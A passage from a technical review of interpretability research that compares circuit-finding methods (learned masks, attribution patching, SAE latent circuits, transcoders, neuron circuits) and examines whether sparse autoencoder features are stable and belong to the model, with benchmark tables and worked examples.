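- the integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR), which is the area under the curve of f against k
- the integrated circuit-model distance (CMD), which is the area between that curve and the line f = 1

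If f were 1 at every size, CPR would be 1 and CMD would be 0. CPR rises as a circuit favours the right answer more strongly, even beyond the level of the full model. CMD penalises any difference from the full model.

Both areas depend mostly on large circuits, because k is on a linear scale. Suppose that with randomly chosen edges, f stays at 0 until the circuit contains half of the model, then rises in a straight line to 1. The CPR would be 0.25 and the CMD 0.75, which are exactly the scores of random circuits on the names task in GPT-2. If a method's circuits failed completely below 1 percent of the edges but were perfect from there on, its CMD would be less than 0.01. A good CMD is therefore little evidence of how well very small circuits work, and the CodeLlama circuits are smaller than any that MIB tests.

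The main alternative to masks is attribution patching with integrated gradients. Plain attribution patching estimates an edge's effect by multiplying the change in its value by the slope of m at the base. Suppose the value is 4 on the base and 0 on the source, and m is the amount by which it exceeds 3, or zero if it doesn't. Replacing the value lowers m by 1, but the slope at the base is 1, so the estimated drop is 4 × 1 = 4. Integrated gradients average the slope over several points between the two inputs. The slope is zero for three quarters of the way, so with enough points the average is about 0.25 and the estimated drop is about 4 × 0.25 = 1. The points can lie between the two input embeddings or, in another version, between the activations at each layer.

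The table compares both versions with UGS on the three task-model combinations where Mueller and colleagues could run UGS. MCQA is the multiple-choice task about colours.

| Measure, task and model | UGS mask | Gradients from inputs | Gradients from activations | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMD: names, GPT-2 small | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.75 |
| CMD: names, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.72 |
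| CMD: MCQA, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| CPR: names, GPT-2 small | 0.97 | 1.85 | 1.82 | 0.25 |
| CPR: names, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.98 | 1.63 | 1.63 | 0.28 |
| CPR: MCQA, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 1.17 | 1.16 | 0.77 | 0.27 |

Mueller and colleagues write in their abstract that attribution and mask methods perform best, but it would be more accurate to say that a mask was competitive with attribution on small models. The evidence for masks comes from one method, tested on three of the eleven combinations. By CMD, the mask does about as well as attribution on the names task and clearly worse on MCQA. Its CPR scores near 1 should not count against it, because it was trained to match the full model, not to outperform it. They also tested a small model that they had trained to contain a known circuit. At ranking that model's edges, the mask scored 0.74 and the two attribution methods scored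 0.71 and 0.81, where guessing gives 0.5.

The results for larger models are missing because UGS didn't fit in the memory of an 80-gigabyte GPU, even with one example at a time. The CodeLlama experiment shows that more hardware can overcome this limit for a similar method, but attribution needs far fewer computing resources.

The choice of replacement also affects these scores. For the names task in GPT-2, plain attribution patching had a CMD of 0.03 with source inputs, 0.29 with means and 0.30 with learned constants. Mueller and colleagues expected this because they also used source inputs to evaluate the circuits, so the gap doesn't show that using source inputs finds a more accurate circuit.

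Masks and attribution can also be combined. Arad and colleagues report that a team led by Mondorf, competing in the 2025 competition based on MIB, used attribution scores as the starting values for Edge Pruning. On MCQA in Qwen, this gave a CMD of 0.07, far better than the 0.20 of UGS and about equal to attribution alone. On the names task in GPT-2, it gave a CPR of 2.37, compared with about 1.9 for attribution from inputs. In Qwen, it did not improve on that attribution method, scoring 1.71 against 1.73 on the same hidden test set. Averaging the scores from Edge Pruning with those from three attribution methods raised CPR to 2.43 in GPT-2 and 1.88 in Qwen.

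### A causal model with a switch

Geiger and colleagues express a circuit claim in the same form as a removal experiment, with three variables: the input X, the output Y and a switch Z. The switch is 0 in a normal run and 1 if researchers have cut all the connections outside the circuit. The rule for the output is

Y = the full model's output if Z = 0, and B(X) if Z = 1

where B is the behaviour that the circuit should produce, such as "is" for singular subjects and "are" for plural ones. The causal model is an exact abstraction of the network if the network still produces B after the cut, on every input that B covers. The faithfulness ratio is a graded version of this test.

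As in removal experiments, the causal model has no variable for the concept itself, which here is the subject's grammatical number. Suppose one researcher thinks an attention head in the circuit copies the number from "manager" to "like", and another thinks it copies the whole word and a later MLP computes the number from it. Both expect the circuit to produce "is", so its success doesn't show which of them is right. A faithful circuit is enough to produce the behaviour, but we don't yet know what its parts compute.

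A stricter test, causal scrubbing, also replaces values inside the circuit. A proposed algorithm determines which inputs should be interchangeable at each point, and swapping values between those inputs should preserve the behaviour. But Geiger and colleagues point out that researchers only use the algorithm to choose inputs and never intervene on it, so in their framework this test too reduces to a causal model with a switch.

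### Models trained to have small circuits

If a circuit is small enough, researchers can try to work out what each part does. Bhaskar and colleagues managed this only for a small region of their CodeLlama circuit. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, at OpenAI, instead trained new transformers in which most weights are zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections.

The models learn to predict Python code. After every training step, the method keeps only the largest weights in each matrix and sets the others to zero. The share it keeps falls gradually, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. The method also sets three quarters of the activations to zero at many points in the network. A node is a single neuron, an attention channel, or a place where a layer reads from or writes to one coordinate of the residual stream. An edge is a single nonzero weight.

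The researchers trained a mask over nodes to find circuits for 20 simple tasks. A step function turns each node's score into 0 or 1, so the model never runs with a node partly removed. The step function has no useful gradient, so training uses the gradient of a sigmoid instead. The loss is the task error plus a penalty for each node in the circuit, and removed nodes are fixed at their mean over the training text. The researchers then chose the number of nodes that brought the task loss to 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86 percent for the right token.

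At any given task loss, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicts code equally well. Part of the gap may come from measuring circuit size in edges, since a dense model connects almost every pair of nodes that can be connected. In a separate test, removing only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task, so the circuits are necessary as well as sufficient.

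One circuit, with 12 nodes and 9 edges, closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The first MLP computes two values at the opening mark. The first value is positive for any quotation mark, and the second is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first value to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the prompt.

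Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over the whole text and treats a high average as a sign of a nested list. The researchers predicted from this that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with a single bracket. The full model made this mistake, as did similarly capable dense models. This result is stronger evidence for the explanation than a good faithfulness score, because the researchers used the explanation to predict an error on inputs unlike those used to find the circuit.

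Gao, Rajaram and colleagues also compared their learned masks with a simpler method that ranks nodes by gradients, and the masks found much smaller circuits at every target loss. This seems to conflict with MIB's results, but MIB compared masks with a method that used integrated gradients. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues also tuned their masks much more thoroughly, with 256 training runs for each combination of model and task, and masks may need such tuning to do well.

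The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, and Gao, Rajaram and colleagues don't expect the method to reach the most capable systems. They chose three circuits that looked simple and interpreted them by hand, which took about a day for each. They also had to remove unnecessary nodes that the masks had left in. They say their circuits don't fully pass causal scrubbing.

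To study an existing dense model, they trained a sparse model alongside it, with small networks called bridges that translate between the two models' activations at each layer. Each bridge resembles a sparse autoencoder whose latents are the sparse model's activations. When they changed the sparse model's activation for quotation mark type and translated that change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. They call these results preliminary.

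*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse models were individually interpretable, which was not the case in dense models.

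## Circuits made of sparse autoencoder features

Weight-sparse transformers have circuits that people can read, but researchers have to train a new model to get them. Marks and colleagues start from an ordinary model and use the latents of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) as the nodes of the circuit. Their method needs prompts and a measure of the behaviour, but no hypothesis about how the model produces it.

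### Latents and errors as nodes

For Pythia-70M, which has six layers, they trained separate SAEs on the embeddings and on each layer's attention output, MLP output and residual stream. For Gemma-2-2B they used the public Gemma Scope SAEs. At each token position, every latent is a node, and so is each SAE's reconstruction error. Because the method keeps the errors, attaching the SAEs leaves the model's output unchanged.

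Dropping the errors would make the model's predictions considerably worse. When Marks and colleagues replaced Pythia's residual stream with its reconstruction at a single layer, the model's loss rose by 0.24 to 0.58, depending on the layer, and a full set of SAEs would combine many such errors. But an error node is a much larger unit than a latent. In Pythia-70M it consists of 512 numbers, and nobody knows what they represent.

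### Scoring nodes and edges

Suppose the base input is "The girl that the teacher sees", the source input has "girls" instead, and m is the log probability of "have" minus that of "has". A node's indirect effect is the change in m when the model runs on the base input with only that node set to its value from the source input. Measuring this exactly would take a separate run for each node, so Marks and colleagues estimate it with integrated gradients, using ten points between the node's two values. Plain attribution patching was accurate for most nodes but underestimated effects in the first MLP and the early residual stream.

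They average the estimated effects over many pairs and keep the nodes whose average effect exceeds a threshold in either direction. If all prompts follow one template, they count the same latent at different positions, such as "girl" and "sees", as separate nodes. For free text, they sum each latent's effects over all positions.

The score of an edge from node u to node d is the change in u times the slope of d with respect to u times the slope of m with respect to d. If u changes by 4 and the slopes are 0.5 and 0.6, the score is 1.2. Edges between the residual streams of neighbouring layers need a correction, because some of the influence passes through the attention layer or MLP between them. If this indirect influence accounts for 0.3 of the 0.5 slope, Marks and colleagues subtract it, leaving a score of 4 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.48 for the direct edge. A second threshold removes the weak edges.

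### A circuit for "has" and "have"

A higher threshold reduced the circuits to 86 nodes in Pythia and 223 in Gemma, few enough to label by hand. In both models, latents at "girl" detect that the subject is singular and affect the verb by two routes. In the simpler one, these latents promote singular verbs in general. In the other, latents detect the start of the relative clause at "that" and its end at "sees". Attention then brings the subject's number to "sees", where further latents raise the probability of "has". Gemma also has latents that track the number of a phrase's main noun and stay active until the phrase ends.

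In Pythia, the circuit for phrases such as "The secretaries near the cars" shares over 85 percent of its latents with the circuit for relative clauses, so the model handles the two grammatical structures in nearly the same way.

Each of the small circuits has a faithfulness of only 0.21. The test also excludes the first third of the circuit, because early latents respond to particular words and the test sentences use different ones. The labelled routes are therefore part of the mechanism, but most of the behaviour depends on unlabelled nodes.

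Researchers can also use the method to look for behaviours that nobody has listed. Marks and colleagues grouped passages of text by what happens inside Pythia when it predicts the next token, then found a circuit for each of thousands of groups. One group consists of number sequences such as "Chapter 1, Chapter 2, Chapter 3". What looked like a single behaviour had several mechanisms, because some latents in the circuit are for counting up in general, while others detect one particular number after a repeated word and pass it on. Marks and colleagues call evaluating these circuits an open problem.

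### Fewer nodes than neurons

With a lower threshold, circuits of SAE latents and error terms explained most of the model's behaviour with about 100 nodes in Pythia and 500 in Gemma. Circuits of neurons needed about 1,500 nodes in Pythia and 50,000 in Gemma to explain half of it. Removing a few nodes from the SAE circuit destroyed the model's performance on the task, while doing the same with neurons required removing hundreds in Pythia and thousands in Gemma.

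Raters also found the latents easier to understand than the neurons. On a scale from 0 to 100, they gave an average score of 62 to the latents most important for agreement, 53 to random latents and 30 to the most important neurons. The raters were machine learning researchers, so other people might give different scores.

The node counts favour SAEs, since one error node holds hundreds of numbers. Marks and colleagues acknowledge this and repeat the test without error nodes. Removing the attention and MLP errors did moderate harm, but removing the residual stream errors severely limited how faithful a circuit of any size could be.

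*Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B*, an interim report from a research training programme, adds that including error nodes in circuits favours bad SAEs. If an SAE always output zero, the error would be the whole hidden vector, and a circuit with one error node per token position would be perfectly faithful without containing any latents. Reporting how much of the effect passes through error nodes would reveal this problem. Marks and colleagues noticed that this share was smaller for better SAEs and suggest using it as a measure of SAE quality.

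### Removing gender from a job classifier

The most practical test of these circuits involves a classifier that has learned the wrong thing. Marks and colleagues trained classifiers on the models' hidden vectors to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. Every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse was a woman, so the labels matched gender as well as they matched profession.

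They computed a circuit for each classifier and examined its latents. They judged 55 of the 67 latents in Pythia's circuit irrelevant to the profession, including one that is active on female-related words in women's biographies. In Gemma's circuit, they judged 43 of 46 irrelevant. They set these latents to zero and, in a second version, also retrained the classifier on the same biased data. They call this method SHIFT. The table gives percentages on balanced data, where the predictions of a classifier that ignores gender would match gender 50 percent of the time. "Worst group" is the lowest of the accuracies for male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

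| Method | Pythia: profession | Pythia: gender | Pythia: worst group | Gemma: profession | Gemma: gender | Gemma: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 | 67.7 | 81.9 | 18.2 |
| Random latents removed | 61.8 | 87.5 | 24.4 | 67.3 | 82.3 | 18.0 |
| Neurons removed, chosen with balanced labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 | 65.1 | 84.3 | 5.6 |
| Latents removed, chosen with balanced labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 | 80.8 | 53.7 | 56.7 |
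| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 51.5 | 50.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 | 95.0 | 52.4 | 92.9 |
| Similarity to 20 job keywords | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 | 90.2 | 50.1 | 86.7 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 | 95.0 | 50.6 | 93.1 |

Reading the latents to choose which ones to remove worked about as well as choosing them with labels that separate gender from profession. Retraining on biased data didn't bring the bias back, presumably because the remaining latents held much less information about gender. The retrained classifiers performed nearly as well as those trained on balanced data.

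A simpler method, which classifies biographies by their similarity to words such as "hospital" and "university", also did well in Gemma. It needs a list of relevant words, whereas SHIFT needs someone to recognise irrelevant latents. The people judging the latents had built the gender bias into the data. Someone who didn't expect the bias might have found it harder to notice.

### A learned mask on Gemma 9B

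An 80-layer model would need 240 SAEs for this method, three per layer. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* uses only four, placed in the residual stream about ten layers apart. Later layers receive information from earlier ones only through the residual stream, and there are no error nodes, so the latents at each of these points must contain all the information the later layers use.

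The method also replaces the threshold with a mask over latents, trained much as in differential binary masking. It sets each latent outside the circuit to its average value at the same position across the task's prompts. Training makes the circuit's logit difference match the full model's while keeping few latents.

On all four tasks the researchers tested, the mask yielded more faithful circuits with fewer latents than integrated gradients did. The advantage was small for agreement across a relative clause and large for Python dictionaries, where the model has to predict either the value stored under a name or the error message that begins with "Traceback". Integrated gradients never recovered more than half of the model's performance on the dictionary task.

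The summary claims that one circuit reaches 95 percent faithfulness with fewer than 20 latents, but doesn't name the task. The circuit is small partly because the latents outside it are replaced with their averages, which carry whatever the prompts have in common, such as "this is Python code" in the Python tasks. Replacing them with zero would probably have required a much larger circuit. A reader also found a mistake in the published code that adds random noise to these averages. Its effect on the results is unknown.

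A trained mask might select latents that can produce the right answer but that the full model doesn't use. To test for this, the researchers removed an agreement circuit of 55 latents from the full model, and the model's preference for the right verb fell to zero. They also trained ten masks with different sparsity penalties, and the smaller circuits were almost entirely contained in the larger ones.

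The circuit for dictionaries relies heavily on latents that are active when a token appears for the second time. These latents respond to any repeated token, so the researchers predicted that a name stored as a value instead of a key would mislead the model. When the dictionary mapped names to ages, Gemma gave 95 percent probability to "1", the correct first digit of Ethan's age, 18. The researchers then reversed the dictionary so that it mapped ages to names. Looking up "Ethan" should now produce an error, but Gemma still gave "1" a probability of 66 percent and gave "Traceback", the start of an error message, only 8 percent.

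The prediction succeeded, but this dictionary contained the pair 18 and "Ethan", so Gemma may have found the name and read the pair backwards. Testing a dictionary that pairs "Ethan", as a value, with something other than an age would help distinguish backwards reading from a simple reaction to the repeated name.

### Why choosing latents together can help

Scoring latents one at a time measures each latent's effect while the rest of the model is intact. In a circuit, most other latents are fixed at their averages, so an important latent may have no effect because all the latents it acts through are fixed.

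Suppose latent U in the first SAE feeds three later latents, each of which raises m by 1, while latent V feeds only latent W, which raises m by 2. In the full model, U has an effect of 3, V and W each have an effect of 2, and the three latents that U feeds each have an effect of 1. A threshold that keeps two latents selects U and either V or W. This circuit recovers nothing, because it leaves out the latents that U feeds, and V and W raise m only if both are kept. Keeping V and W would recover 2 of the total of 5.

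A mask can find this pair because all its weights start partly open. Opening V wider raises m as long as W is partly open, and vice versa, so both receive a useful gradient. If the sparsity penalty closes the three latents that depend on U, U no longer has any effect, and the penalty closes it too.

Duplicate latents cause a different failure. If either of two latents is enough for the right answer, changing one alone has no effect, so both get a score of zero and the threshold may drop both. When a mask removes one, the other becomes necessary, so the mask keeps at least one. The circuit may still leave out a duplicate that the model uses.

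The interim report offers the first kind of explanation as a hypothesis, supported only by a toy example. The researchers propose testing it by scoring latents again inside a circuit chosen by threshold, to see how many have lost their effect. The mask also has an advantage because it is trained directly on the logit difference that the test measures. In the MIB comparison of edges, masks did no better overall than attribution, so the result for latents may depend on the type of node or on where the SAEs are placed. A reader suggested repeating the experiment with neurons, and the researchers said they wanted to do so.

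### What the gaps between autoencoders hide

The mask selects only nodes, not the edges between them. It may show that "singular subject" matters at one SAE and "expect a singular verb" at the next, but about ten attention layers and ten MLPs lie between them. Researchers can describe this block's inputs and outputs without learning which attention head moved the information or which MLP changed it. With a single SAE after the last layer, a circuit could recover the behaviour almost perfectly while explaining almost nothing about how the model produces it.

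Information that passes through layers unchanged also makes the circuits larger. In the task where the model must complete a sentence with "Mary", the circuit must keep a latent for the name at all four SAEs, even if nothing in between changes it. The circuits for this task contained many latents for individual names, which made them hard to analyse. The interim report proposes training SAEs on the difference between the residual stream at two points, such as layers 10 and 20, so that they represent only what the layers in between add. This would make the circuits smaller, but the order of the steps within those ten layers would still be unknown.

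### Transcoders and attribution graphs

An SAE trained on an MLP's output describes that output, but not how the MLP computed it. A transcoder replaces the MLP's computation. It has the same structure as an SAE, but it receives the MLP's input and learns to predict the MLP's output from a few active latents. Each latent reads the hidden vector along one direction w and writes along another direction v. If we leave out rescaling, a latent i with activation fᵢ contributes fᵢ(vᵢ · wⱼ) to the input of a later latent j at the same position, without passing through an unexplained MLP. For example, an activation of 3 and a dot product of 0.5 give a contribution of 1.5.

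Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (March 2025) replaces all the MLPs of an 18-layer model with a cross-layer transcoder, whose latents can write to the outputs of several later layers. It leaves the attention layers unchanged. According to *Paper of the Day*, a summary of the work, the method freezes the attention weights and the rescaling factors at their values for one prompt. With these fixed, all effects between latents are linear, so the contributions to each latent add up.

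The result is an attribution graph for that prompt. In *circuit-tracer*, an open-source tool for drawing such graphs, the nodes are the active latents, the input tokens, the output logits and error nodes for the transcoders' reconstruction errors. The edges are the direct effects between nodes.

Because attention is frozen, the graph can't explain why a head attended to a particular token. It can also mispredict the effects of larger changes. In the earlier attention example, "manager" had a score of 3 and a weight of 0.80. If a change to "manager" lowers its score to 1, the real weight falls to 0.35, but the graph still uses 0.80.

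*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) adds the missing explanation to the attribution graphs. Once the rescaling is fixed, the query and the key for an attention score each depend linearly on a hidden vector. If both hidden vectors are sums of features, the score is a sum with one term for each pair of features, and these terms show which pairs caused the head to attend where it did.

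Because a graph describes a substitute for the original model, researchers check it by changing the values of some latents and observing whether the output changes as the graph implies. For instance, if the graph for a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas leads from "Texas" latents to "Austin", suppressing the "Texas" latents should make "Austin" less likely. This tests only the latents that researchers change, not every edge in the graph.

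A companion paper applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Willison highlights the paper's finding that the model used similar circuits for the same prompt in three languages. Anthropic writes in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) that the graphs only partially reveal the model's steps.

### Circuits of neurons can be just as small

The case for building circuits from latents rests partly on the poor performance of circuits built from neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier studies used the wrong neurons. The baseline of Marks and colleagues used the coordinates of the MLP's output, which has no privileged basis. Arora's group instead uses the activations of the MLP's wider hidden layer, which has one.

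They repeated the agreement tests on Llama 3.1 8B, with 300 training pairs and 40 test pairs for each of the four sentence types. For comparison, they used the Llama Scope SAEs and allowed error nodes. With integrated gradients, circuits of middle-layer neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs, but somewhat larger than circuits of SAE latents.

RelP, a different way of scoring nodes, closed the remaining gap. It uses the same idea as the attribution graphs but keeps the original MLPs. When it computes gradients, it treats attention weights, rescaling factors and part of the MLP's nonlinear function as constants. This doesn't change the model's output, and it requires one backward pass instead of the ten used for integrated gradients.

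RelP also has to correct for a multiplication inside Llama's MLPs. If a neuron's value is 3 × 2 = 6, the slope is 2 for the first factor and 3 for the second. Multiplying each factor by its slope gives each a score of 6, for a total of 12. RelP halves both scores so that they add up to the neuron's actual value of 6.

With these changes, about 200 neurons were enough for almost perfect faithfulness, and removing them destroyed almost all of the model's performance on the task. RelP slightly improved circuits built from MLP-output SAEs but not those built from residual-stream SAEs. In tests with integrated gradients on Gemma 2 2B and 9B, neurons were also competitive with SAEs, and increasing the size of the 2B model's SAEs from 16,000 to 65,000 latents made little difference.

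The comparison is strong evidence against the claim that neurons need far larger circuits, especially since the error nodes should have helped the SAEs. But it covers only one simple kind of grammar, and circuits become much larger when they include the connections between neurons. Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 edges to reach 80 percent faithfulness. RelP's advantage as a scoring method may also be specific to small units. On MIB's circuits of attention heads and MLPs in Llama, the average distance from the full model was 0.08 for both RelP and plain attribution patching.

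Small circuits can be hard to understand. Arora and colleagues traced the question about Dallas in the instruction-tuned version of Llama and found 257 important neurons. They picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups that matched Anthropic's, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". For five of the six groups, changing the group's strength altered the model's top answer. Suppressing the "Texas" neurons, for example, made the model name the capital of another state. For most of 50 such questions, adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron changed the answer from the capital to the state.

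These interventions show that some neurons have specific and predictable effects. But the researchers chose the 23 neurons based on their descriptions, and some of the labels fit loosely. One neuron in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group responds to words ending in "un". Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. They also didn't repeat the experiment on professors and nurses, in which removing latents worked much better than removing neurons. That experiment used neurons from the older baseline, so whether neurons inside the MLPs would do better is still untested.

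## Whether the features belong to the model or to the autoencoder

If we read a circuit made of latents as a list of the steps a model takes, we assume that the latents are the units the model itself computes with, and not just a convenient way for a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to divide up hidden vectors. If that assumption is right, an SAE should do much better with directions learned from the model than with random ones. SAEs trained separately on the same model should also find the same latents, and changing a single latent should change what the model does in the way its label suggests.

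### Random directions as a control

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first tested SAEs on artificial data with known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and built each vector from about 20 of them. They trained SAEs with 3,200 latents and the correct sparsity, and counted a direction as found if some latent had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it (the dot product after both are scaled to length 1). When all features were equally common, three of the four designs explained about 67 percent of the variance but found almost none of the true directions. The BatchTopK SAE found 3 of the 3,200, while a top-k SAE found 99.9 percent.

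When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, all four designs explained about 71 percent of the variance. The top-k SAE found 43 percent of the feature directions and the others found 7 to 9 percent, nearly all of them for the most common features. The test was crowded, with the number of active features equal to 20 percent of the number of dimensions, compared with 3 to 14 percent in the SAEs that the same group trained on Gemma 2 2B. But it shows that an SAE can reconstruct vectors fairly well from the wrong directions.

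In a real model nobody knows the true directions, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with three handicapped versions:

- A frozen decoder keeps its random directions throughout training. Only the encoder learns.
- A frozen encoder reads the hidden vector along random directions. Training adjusts only the thresholds and the decoder.
- A softly frozen decoder can change its directions, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

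The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. The probing column gives the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the most informative latent; guessing would give 0.5. The editing column gives the RAVEL score for latents selected using a learned binary mask.

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
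| Softly frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The paper's abstract claims that the baselines match fully trained SAEs, but this comparison uses the best baseline for each measure, and no single baseline comes close on all of them. Across two models and three layers, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons on variance explained, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing.

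Many of the ties in editing are uninformative because, at two of the three layers, the trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53, and an intervention that does nothing would score about 0.5. At the layer in the table, where the trained SAE edits well, both fully frozen versions are clearly worse.

The softly frozen decoder matches the trained SAE there, but it is less random than its name suggests. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction at right angles to that point, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. In 2,304 dimensions, almost every feature is nearly at right angles to a random starting point, so each latent can learn a large part of a feature. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the limit to 0.95, which allows a similarity of only 0.31 to a direction at right angles, the editing score was 0.68. It was 0.56 when the decoder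 had the same kind of random start but could not move. A small learned component seems to account for much of the improvement over a fully frozen decoder.

The baselines weaken the evidence from labels more. Automatic labels predicted with 0.90 accuracy which passages would activate a latent in the trained SAE, and with 0.88 accuracy in the softly frozen one. Even with a frozen encoder, where what each latent responds to is random, about 30 percent of latents scored above 0.7.

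Heap, Lawson and colleagues ran the opposite control in 2025, training ordinary SAEs on language models with random weights. According to a summary in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026), these SAEs still got plausible automatic labels. A transformer with random weights has learned nothing from text, but it still gives each token its own embedding, so a latent can follow a word or a group of words. A good label therefore shows that a latent tracks some pattern in the text, but not that the model learned the pattern.

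Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a rejection of SAEs, and recommend training the three baselines alongside any new design. That seems right. Trained SAEs do learn something from the model, but less than one would infer from their scores without a control.

### Different seeds, different latents

A number called the seed determines the random weights an SAE starts training from. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same hidden vectors in the same order and changed only the seed. They paired the latents of two SAEs one to one to maximize the average similarity. They counted a pair as shared if the two latents' encoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 and their decoder directions did too.

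Two SAEs with 32,000 latents each, trained on Pythia-160M, had 42 percent of their latents in common. Two with 131,000 latents each, trained on Llama 3 8B, had 30 percent in common. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35 percent of the latents in any one of them had no counterpart in the other eight. Longer training increased the overlap between SAEs, but adding latents reduced it.

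The unshared latents were active less often and had worse labels on average, but some were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.87 out of 1. Its counterpart in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 to it and responded to fragments of words. So a single SAE misses interpretable latents that another run would find.

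Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 top-k SAEs with 16,384 latents on GPT-2. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75 percent of the other SAEs. This figure is much higher, but the SAEs were smaller and only the decoder directions had to match. Most latents reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none.

The unstable latents mattered less. Because they were active less often, four times as many of them were removed as stable ones, but removing them still did far less harm to both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions. They also responded to more superficial patterns. The word "substring" appeared in 39 percent of their labels, compared with 11 percent for stable latents.

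Gerasimov and colleagues argue that the unstable latents are not noise. Different runs find the same region of the space and divide it up differently. For example, suppose one SAE has three latents along the axes (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another has the directions

(2/3, 2/3, −1/3), (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3), (2/3, −1/3, 2/3)

These are also at right angles to one another and span the same three dimensions. But every cosine similarity between the two sets is 0.67 or −0.33, so at a threshold of 0.7 the SAEs share no latents.

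In GPT-2, the unstable directions from one seed captured most of the variation among those from another. Some of this overlap would happen by chance, because the unstable directions effectively fill about 60 percent of the dimensions. A classifier trained to tell unstable directions from the rest in one SAE worked almost as well on an SAE with a different seed, which is better evidence that the unstable directions lie in a characteristic part of the space.

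### Consistency as a goal

*Position* draws a more optimistic conclusion from seed dependence, and proposes that researchers routinely measure consistency and design SAEs to improve it. If the latents are inconsistent, researchers have to label them again after every training run, and nobody can replicate a circuit made of them. The paper measures consistency as the average cosine similarity after one-to-one matching, ignoring sign, and top-k SAEs reached 0.80 on a language model's hidden vectors.

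This conflicts with an overlap of 42 percent less than it may seem to. If four matched pairs have similarities of 1, 1, 0.6 and 0.6, the average is 0.8, but only half the pairs pass a threshold of 0.7. The two papers do disagree about which design to use. *Position* recommends top-k, whereas Paulo and Belrose found SAEs with an L1 penalty more consistent, even at the same sparsity.

The case for top-k rests partly on a theorem about sparse codes. Suppose each vector is an exact sum of at most k directions, and no two codes of this kind produce the same vector. Then a suitable set of examples determines the directions completely, apart from their order and scale. For M directions, the theorem's set contains

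k × (number of ways to choose k of the M directions)²

examples. With 16 directions and k = 3, that is 3 × 560² = 940,800. In an artificial test of this size, the directions of a top-k SAE had an average similarity of 0.97 to the true ones, compared with 0.63 for a standard SAE, with only 50,000 examples. For the SAEs of Gerasimov and colleagues, with 16,384 latents and k = 64, the formula gives a number with over 360 digits. Real SAEs also have reconstruction error, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that they will agree.

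Even if autoencoders agreed on their latents, that would not prove that the latents are the model's own units. Principal component analysis gives the same directions every time, but this doesn't show that the model computes with them. Autoencoders can also agree because they started from the same random seed. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in Gemma Scope did, which may explain some of the similarity that other researchers found between its layers.

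To make latents more stable, Gerasimov and colleagues pooled them from several runs, removed near-duplicates and used those that reappeared most often as the starting point for a new SAE. After brief further training, this SAE rebuilt hidden vectors about as well as an ordinary one and had more stable latents.

### Dictionaries of different sizes

Researchers choose the number of latents, so if SAEs found the model's own units, a larger SAE should contain the units that a smaller one finds, perhaps with some that the smaller one missed. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, 2025) tests this by moving latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one, a procedure called stitching. Some of these latents improve the smaller SAE's reconstruction, which means that it lacked the information they carry. Others can only replace latents in the smaller SAE that behave similarly.

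Larger SAEs don't solve the problem, because their latents are often not basic units either. Leask shows this with a meta-SAE, an SAE trained on the decoder directions of another SAE instead of on hidden vectors. It rewrites each latent as a sparse sum of other directions. For example, it might split a latent for French cheese into "French" and "cheese". In practice, the latents of a larger SAE often broke down into combinations of latents from a smaller one.

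Besides splitting features, a larger SAE can also replace separate latents with one that combines them. No size therefore gives a list of features that is both complete and made of the simplest parts. Leask suggests either looking for such a list with other methods or choosing the size that suits the task.

### Removing one latent

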